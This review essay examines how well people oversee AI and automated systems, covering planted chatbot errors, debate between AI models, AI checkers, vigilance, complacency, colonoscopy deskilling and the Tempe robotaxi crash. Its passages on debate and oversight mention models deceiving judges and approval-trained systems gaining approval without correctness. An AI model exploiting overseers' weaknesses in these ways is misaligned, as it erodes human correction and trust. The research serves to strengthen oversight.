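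People don't report errors they fail to recognise, so the number they miss in ordinary work is hard to measure. Researchers therefore set tasks where the right answer is known to them but not to the participants, and some insert the errors themselves.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook, access to search engines, a button under every answer for reporting problems, and a small bonus for using it. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of their practice problems right, compared with 60–66%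 for those who did not.

The learners could have looked up any answer, but often saw no reason to. Some assumed that the chatbot knew better. Others checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. An expert can do this safely because most errors will conflict with something the expert knows, but a beginner may notice no conflict. In a separate experiment on mathematics tutoring, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, learners with more prior knowledge were also better at recognising wrong feedback from an AI. The 15% figure may be low for a professional overseer, since the statistics learners were not there to audit a chatbot.

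*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a machine translation experiment that comes closer to accept-or-reject review. Participants were 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. They saw 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance and decided whether each was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and the other ten, which contained deliberate errors, unsafe. Participants decided on each translation first without help and then with one of four aids.

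Two of the aids assessed the translation directly. One highlighted likely errors in the Spanish text, and the other was a short written assessment by a language model. The other two let people compare the texts themselves in English. One was a back-translation, in which software turned the Spanish back into English. The other was a table of questions about the text, with answers from the original next to answers from the back-translation. All the aids except the highlights improved people's decisions, and the table of questions helped most. The direct assessments led people to change their minds more often, but also to switch more often from a right decision to a wrong one.

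Highlighting a Spanish word alerts an English speaker to a possible error but does not show whether the error matters. With a back-translation, they can quickly check the meaning by comparing two English sentences. However, the software can make a new error when translating back, or hide an old one. Participants also remained better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who could not read one of the languages relied too much on flawed translations because they had no way to evaluate them, not because they were confident the translations were correct. Experiencing the effects of the errors made them reconsider how they would use translations in future.

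Warnings can reduce this reliance, but a warning on every answer does not show which answers are wrong. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Shorter answers helped learners detect logical errors, perhaps because they had less text to search.

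### Judging a whole answer

Planted errors make the overseer's task easier in some ways. The experimenter chooses errors that an expert can describe, and usually includes many of them. An overseer of a real system has to decide whether a whole answer is right when it may contain no error, or one that no experimenter would have thought of.

The first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* tested this with errors that a model made by itself. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. On their own, they got 55% right. They then discussed each question for about seven minutes with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions. After the conversations, people got 71% right, but they would have got 75%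 by always agreeing with the model.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the hit rate and the false rejection rate. GPT-3.5 gave each participant one wrong answer, 192 in total, and people chose the right answer in 72 of those cases, a hit rate of about 38%. To end up at 71% overall, they must also have rejected about 18% of its right answers. With only two options, rejecting an answer meant choosing the other one, and people introduced more errors than they removed. If they could have referred rejected answers to an expert, the same judgements would have been worthwhile when an error was more than about 2.4 times as bad as a referral. Once an error was about five times as bad, referring every question would have been better.

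The 38% figure overstates how well people judged the answers, because in 20 of the 72 cases GPT-3.5 produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 people got there by mistake, by luck or through outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

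The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%.

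Doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and even when they could earn $15 for each question they got right. The researchers suggest that people found support for some of the claims in an answer and took it as support for the conclusion. Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right. That group is too small for a firm comparison, but two of the ten did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

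In an earlier experiment with a more hopeful result, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success could have come from people answering the questions they knew and leaving the rest to the model. That strategy is sensible, but it doesn't help an overseer who knows none of the answers.

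### Debate and other aids to judgement

A person who cannot judge one answer may still be able to choose between two. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. The judge would only have to recognise a flaw in an argument once the other side had pointed it out.

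Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. They recruited 30 people and kept 21 after training and a test. The AI debaters could read and quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Some judges instead heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges answered 60% of questions correctly with no help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with a debate. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories scored 89% on similar questions.

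The judges lacked information, not skill, since they could have answered the questions if they had read the story. They could also trust the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such evidence, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to an AI-only task. The researchers divided 507 non-experts among five set-ups and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange with Claude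 Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

| Experiment | Before help or without it | With one AI adviser | With arguments for both answers | Always agreeing with the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | 55% | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Carro and colleagues, adviser group | 51% | 49% | not tested | about 50% |
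| Carro and colleagues, debate group | 41% | not tested | 58% | no adviser |

Carro and colleagues' result is encouraging but modest. Guessing would get 50%, and the debate group started about ten points below the adviser group, so some of its improvement may be chance. The difference between 58% and 88% matters a great deal for a veto. Suppose one debater defends the output of a system that errs 1% of the time, and the judge is equally accurate whichever side is right. A judge who is right 88% of the time is worth having if an error is more than about 15 times as bad as a fallback. For a judge who is right 58% of the time, an error would have to be about 74 times as bad, and for one who guesses, 100 times.

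Combining several people's judgements helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Voting can cancel out individual mistakes if most people are slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a good debate may make that true even when nobody in the group understands the subject.

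People's confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether they were right. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, as they were in about two-thirds of their judgements. Carro and colleagues' participants were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but they did so in only 28% of judgements. An overseer could use confidence to decide which cases to refer to someone else. The freelancers' results in *Confirmation bias* show that this can go wrong if people see the AI's answer first and then look for evidence by themselves.

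The single advisers in both debate experiments are a weak comparison because they were wrong half the time by design, while real systems usually choose their own answer and are right more often. *Confirmation bias* stated in 2025 that its researchers knew of no published test in which human judges with a special procedure did better than judges who consulted a modern frontier model that had picked its own answer. The paper's first experiment came closest. Half the participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before talking to it, which significantly raised their hit rate, meaning their accuracy when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

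Across these experiments, aids tended to raise the hit rate when they gave people something to compare for themselves, such as two opposing arguments, a genuine quotation or a back-translation. Aids that gave the AI's verdict or further instructions were less reliable. Error highlights and GPT-4's lists of things to look up did not improve accuracy, while written assessments of translations improved it but also led some people to abandon correct decisions. A lone adviser mainly moved people towards whatever it argued for. When Khan and colleagues selected a lone adviser's most persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate, which illustrates how training an AI system on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

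### AI systems as checkers

If people are poor judges of work they could not do, AI systems might check it for them. Experiments on AI checkers can separate abilities that are hard to measure in people, though they cannot show how well people would check such work.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, in which experts had marked the errors. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was. Some models did well on the first question and much worse on the second. The best model scored 0.97 out of 1 at telling sound arguments about whether a piece of code was correct from flawed ones, but correctly described the flaw in only 77% of the flawed ones. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion for a wrong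 reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these and human programmers in 26%, though the experts often disagreed about what the flaw was.

A checker that rejects an incorrect answer for the wrong reason still stops an error. But Recchia and colleagues argue that unless we know which flaws a checker has found, we can't be confident that it will do as well on harder problems. It may have relied on a superficial feature that happens to accompany errors in easy cases.

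*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems. Like Ki and colleagues' participants, who judged translations, the models are better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones. They tend to miss small errors in nearly correct solutions. They check more accurately when given explicit criteria, which fits the idea that checkers need a visible standard.

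*Hard2Verify* (2025) seems to offer only weak evidence to the contrary. On very hard mathematics problems, models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. But a model that marked every step as correct would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the result shows only that the models checked more accurately than someone who accepts everything.

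*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models could check logical and mathematical work more easily than answers that depended on recalling facts. Models also gained more from being checked by a model from a different family than from checking themselves or being checked by a related model, probably because related models make similar mistakes. Debate is less dependable with AI judges than with people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that fall was not statistically significant.

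Better systems may also make errors that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, AI checkers detected the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones, and models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker AI system tries to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw became stronger.

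## How monitoring without doing erodes attention and skill

Half of the Spanish translations in Ki and colleagues' experiment contained errors, so participants saw errors often. A person who oversees a good AI system may go for weeks without seeing one and have little to do. Watching a system teaches people less about it than operating it does, and few people can keep watching closely when nothing happens. Many start to rely on the system instead of checking it, and any skill they had at doing the task themselves may fade.

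### What people learn by controlling a system

In the 1970s, researchers disagreed about whether pilots would notice a fault sooner while flying an aircraft or while watching an autopilot fly it. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) describes two experiments with opposite results. In one, people who only watched took two to five times as long to notice a change in the system as people who controlled it. In the other, people noticed faults sooner when they watched.

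Wickens and Kessel had a theory of why controlling a system might help a person notice its faults. Noticing a fault takes an internal model (an idea of how the system normally behaves) and information about how it is behaving now. Someone at the controls knows what they have just told the system to do and can compare that with what it did. They can also feel their own hands starting to correct for the fault. Someone watching an autopilot has only the display, though they have less to do and can give the display more attention.

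Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, tested the theory on 18 male students over six days. They either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched a simulated autopilot do it. About five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, the cursor began to respond differently to the controls and became much harder to keep steady. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout.

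The students who controlled the cursor noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who monitored. When they switched to monitoring, they kept some of this advantage over students who had monitored from the start. Three days of monitoring did not make students measurably better at monitoring, and gave them at most a small head start in controlling, which was gone by the second day of testing. Kessel and Wickens (1982) also report in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* that monitors who had previously controlled the system relied on different cues from those who had not.

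Monitoring may even have interfered with learning. In the 1977 experiment, the same five people took both roles, and controlling gave them only about a fifth of the advantage it gave the students. Monitors did equally well in both experiments, but people at the controls did worse if they had also spent time monitoring. Kessel and Wickens suspected that these people had learned to depend on the display and neglect what they could feel. That explanation is doubtful, because in a later test by the two researchers, people detected faults just as well using a joystick with no resistance.

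*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews this research and finds that the results still conflict. For example, when 15 professional pilots landed a flight simulator with no visibility, they missed faults only in the part of the flying they did by hand. Gawron favours the engineer William Rouse's suggestion that controlling a system by hand helps people detect faults when it provides clues to a fault and leaves them enough attention to use those clues. Keeping a cursor on a target meets both conditions, but landing with no visibility may take up all of a pilot's attention.

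These were all laboratory or simulator experiments, and the faults Kessel and Wickens used were changes in the thing being controlled, not mistakes by the autopilot. Years of driving may help a person notice that a car's brakes feel wrong, but are less likely to help them notice that the software has mistaken a pedestrian for a bicycle. Someone who lacks the skill for a task also cannot build an internal model by doing it. An emergency physician, for example, would first have to learn to read head scans.

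### Errors that rarely come

People who watch for occasional signals detect fewer of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Gawron reports that stimulants, loud noise and the threat of electric shock all improved detection in experiments of this kind. Longer and more frequent signals also helped, but making signals more frequent in a driverless car would mean making the car err more often.

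*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief. A medical image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The vigilance decrement is therefore most relevant to monitoring, where a driver who looks away for a few seconds can miss the only sign of trouble, as in Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. In accept-or-reject review, the overseer can usually look again.

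People miss rare targets even in still images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this effect, now known as the low-prevalence effect, in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. So an overseer who catches 93% of errors in a test where half the cases contain one might catch only 70% at work, where errors are much rarer.

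The effect also appears in breast cancer screening, which in North America finds only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe compared how well specialists read the same mammograms in an ordinary screening clinic and in a test where cancer was common. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport security officers and for people looking for hazards on the road.

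Detection may depend on how rare each kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system that errs once in a hundred cases may make dozens of kinds of error, each as rare as the items that players usually missed.

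Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In some laboratory tasks, people see the target but are so used to answering "no" that they do so too quickly, and they correct the mistake if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the images and attributed most misses to wandering attention. A button for undoing an answer would help with hasty responses but not with mind wandering.

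The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on them. It also increased false alarms, so at least part of the improvement probably came from a greater willingness to say "yes". Szalma (1997), however, found that training with feedback made people more cautious about responding on some vigilance tasks.

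Some of this reluctance to report a target is reasonable, because false rejections also do harm. But a missed cancer does far more harm than a further test, and the mammography results suggest that specialists don't fully account for this difference.

### Leaving the checking to the machine

Rare targets are easy to miss even when people search alone. When an automated system has already searched, they also have a reason to look less carefully. Researchers use the term complacency for checking a system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, such as overlooking a bleed because the AI tool did not mark it, and errors of commission. For example, an emergency physician might treat a healthy patient because the tool reported a bleed.

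In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People who must divide their attention will naturally give less of it to the task that seems to be going well.

In an experiment by Parasuraman and three colleagues, summarised by Gawron, participants had to keep a cursor on target and manage a fuel system by hand while also dealing with engine malfunctions. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they checked the engine themselves and less than 40% when they monitored an automated system that checked it. Pilots also did poorly as monitors, detecting less than 60%. In another experiment, people caught a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more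 reliable.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which people too often overrode a reliable aid. The difference may be how much else participants had to do. Someone who judges one case at a time, with the aid's answer in front of them, has plenty of opportunity to disagree with it, while someone with three tasks may not look at the automated one at all. An overseer can also have both problems, ignoring the system for most of a shift and wrongly overruling it the few times they look.

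Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible to complacency and automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Working in a team does not reliably prevent automation bias either.

Warnings can help if they are specific. In a 1968 experiment in Gawron's review, pilots in a simulator monitored an autopilot during landing approaches. They missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot drifted slowly off course, and 39 of 216 in which it stopped controlling the aircraft. A caution light reduced the number of misses, but such a light requires equipment that can detect the failure. An AI tool that misreads a scan with high confidence has not detected an error, so it has no basis for triggering a warning.

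### Skill that fades with disuse

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. Unusual situations demand the most skill, but the operator gets little practice because the machine does the routine work. As the automation improves, the operator practises even less and is less prepared when it fails.

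Medicine now has some direct evidence on this from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen.

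Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the tool was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

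Before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

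The study was observational, however, and the centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the tool to 1,382 after it, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

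After the tool's introduction, endoscopists who used it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate AI's benefit if they compare it with unaided work that exposure to AI has already made worse. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also lower the rates both with and without AI, so AI may not have caused the fall. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back whether or not anything has changed. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed almost the same, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

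*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Two other studies of colonoscopy did not find deskilling. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), endoscopists at a Japanese centre worked with and without AI for three years, and their detection rate without it did not decline. That study was not randomised either, and the endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over the three years.

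The more informative comparison comes from a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

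| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group in the Norwegian study did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it, and the study was large enough to make a big loss of skill unlikely. Its results are compatible with a fall of up to about 24% in the odds of finding a polyp for the experienced endoscopists and 21% for the inexperienced. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma without AI fell by about 31%.

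The two studies could both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may disappear once AI is withdrawn. An endoscopist who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less actively on a day without marks, but soon return to their old habits if the marks stop for good. In earlier eye-tracking research, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, which supports this explanation. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

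Even a temporary habit matters for oversight, because an overseer works alongside the AI every day. An adenoma goes undetected and unremoved whether the endoscopist has lost the ability to find it or has merely stopped looking.

Some doctors object to calling this deskilling. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who puts less effort into scanning for polyps may put more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when AI is missing or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with the AI turned off. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. One of those co-authors, Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Norwegian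 study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Newcomers who never learn

The Polish endoscopists learned their skill long before AI arrived, but people who start work after its arrival may never learn it. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants in 1983. The people who monitored the plants at the time had once run them by hand, and she warned that the plants were depending on skills that later generations of operators would not have.

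The two problems need different remedies. Someone who has lost a skill may recover it with practice, and usually remembers something of what good work looks like. A newcomer who never learned the skill needs to be taught from the beginning, and may not know what they are missing. A newcomer's lack of skill is also harder for an organisation to detect, because there are no earlier results to compare with, as there are for a veteran.

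Kessel and Wickens's students were newcomers too, and those who only monitored did not get better at it. There is less evidence in medicine, but it is more encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI and showed no measurable loss of skill after it was removed, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. They also gained months of general experience during the study, which could have hidden some harm, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in later independent work than those who trained without it. They studied only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

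An AI that marks polyps on a screen may also be unusually good for teaching. The trainee still moves the camera, sees each mark straight away and can look at what the AI has found. They would learn less from a system that did the whole examination and produced a report.

Gawron describes an experiment with 30 maritime students that suggests this difference matters. The students had to deal with faults in a simulated ship's systems. Some used an automatic aid that diagnosed each fault for them, while others used an interactive aid that made them enter readings from the affected part first. Both aids gave the same advice, but students with the automatic one took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the aids, students who had used the interactive one approached problems in a more structured way.

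### The claim that overseeing degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that writes software may ask its user to approve one action after another. The user tires of reading the requests and starts approving them by habit. They also write less code themselves, so they understand less of what they approve.

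Mitchell and colleagues add a step that was absent from the industrial plants Bainbridge described. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make errors harder to notice. Users would then scrutinise the next version even less, and their approvals would be a worse guide to whether it works. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure it in a deployed system.

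Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it goes along. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. These reasons explain why adapting would be harder, but only studies that follow overseers over time could show whether they manage it.

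The slogan also overstates the evidence. Most of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to do their work, and much of the harm may come from no longer doing the task, whether or not they oversee the AI. Kessel and Wickens found that monitoring taught people little, not that it made them worse. Rare errors and competing tasks do weaken attention, and the evidence for this is much stronger than for lost skill. An overseer who could never do the task has no skill at it to lose, but their attention can still fail.

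Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking overseers to record their own answer before they see the AI's, which can stop them from simply adopting it. On an AI-only task, however, the overseer may have no answer worth recording. Breaks, shorter shifts and planted errors do not depend on the overseer's ability to do the task. If an overseer misses several planted errors, their employer can give them a rest or move them to other work. Planted errors also make errors more common, which resembles the one remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues, but may also increase false rejections.

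For people who can still do the task, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same job. The Polish endoscopists already had a similar arrangement. They worked without the tool on some days, and their detection rate on those days fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating was not enough to prevent it.

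## Drivers and passengers inside automated cars

The person inside an automated car can do less about its errors at each higher SAE automation level, and some robotaxis that now carry the public have no steering wheel or pedals.

| Position | What they can perceive | What they can decide | What they can do | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at Level 2 | The road and the car's behaviour, while they are watching | Whether the car is about to make a mistake | Steer or brake at once | Often a few seconds, usually with no alert |
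| Driver at Level 3 | Perhaps nothing of the road until the alert | How to handle a scene they have only just looked at | Steer or brake after taking over | From several seconds to most of a minute |
| Passenger at Level 4 | The view from the windows and a screen | Whether to ask for a stop or for help | Request a stop or call support | The car does not wait for them |
| Passenger in a car without a wheel | The view from the windows and a screen | Whether to ask for a stop or for help | Request a stop or call support, but never drive | No takeover is possible |

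### Watching the road at Level 2

A Level 2 driver usually has the skill to correct the car, but has to know in time that it is about to fail. The car seldom warns them because it usually hasn't detected its own mistake. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers describe taking over. One was heading for an object in the road and noticed it only when their fiancé pointed it out. Another was waiting to turn right and saw a woman waiting to cross. They guessed that the car would turn into her when the light changed, and it did turn towards her. That driver knew the car's behaviour well enough to predict the mistake, which gave them more time to react than any alert would have.

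Most drivers seem to lose some of this foresight when the car is driving. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people mostly responded to hazards early when they drove by hand. With hands-off automation, they first responded later, with less time left before a collision.

Drivers supervising automation can crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people used highly reliable automation in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also tried explicitly telling people about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object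 while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the car did. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act, because the car had handled everything for half an hour. A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road would not have flagged any of the 21 drivers. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the researchers will keep them safe, so a smaller share could fail to act on a public road. But the obstacle was in plain view, and avoiding it took only ordinary driving skill. The researchers conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car only assists.

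### The Tempe crash

Uber wanted its test car in Tempe to drive itself eventually, but when the car hit a pedestrian in March 2018, the operator behind the wheel had the job of a Level 2 driver. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines why neither the software nor the operator prevented the crash and presents findings about the system, the operator and the company.

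The software misclassified Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, and never predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, because she was not at a crosswalk, the software could not predict that she would cross. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and alerted the operator one second later.

Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when a crash was already unavoidable, and relied on the operator to reduce the impact. The car had been travelling at 45 mph and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Hard braking from the moment the software recognised the emergency would probably have brought the impact speed below 30 mph. Uber had also deactivated the converted Volvo's original collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, which the NTSB says removed a layer of protection.

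The operator was on her second loop of an established test route, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It ruled out operator tiredness, drugs, inexperience and ignorance of the system as causes, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

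The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Fortune reported that, less than five months before the crash, the company had cut its operators from two per car to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

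Uber had therefore relied almost entirely on the operator's attention to protect against the software's errors, in a job that tends to wear attention down. Some of its remedies did not depend on later operators paying more attention. It made the Volvo's emergency braking available again while Uber's software was driving, and told the NTSB that new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

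### Taking over at Level 3

A Level 3 driver may be watching a video quite legitimately when the car asks them to drive. The takeover then goes roughly like this:

1. The car gives an alert by sound, light or vibration. This starts the time budget, which is the time left until the automation reaches its limit.
2. The driver looks up and finds the road.
3. They work out what is wrong and choose a response, such as braking or changing lanes.
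4. They put their hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, then brake or steer.
5. They correct that first movement, check the traffic around them and settle into steady driving.

Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the alert to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. If there is no alert, they measure from when the hazard appears. Takeover time doesn't include anything after the driver's first action. A driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the scene can therefore have a short takeover time but little control of the car.

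Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over if they were holding a phone or another device, and 1.19 seconds longer if their eyes had been closed beforehand. They took over 1.41 seconds faster after an alert they could hear than after one they could only see. The last two differences are each based on five or fewer studies.

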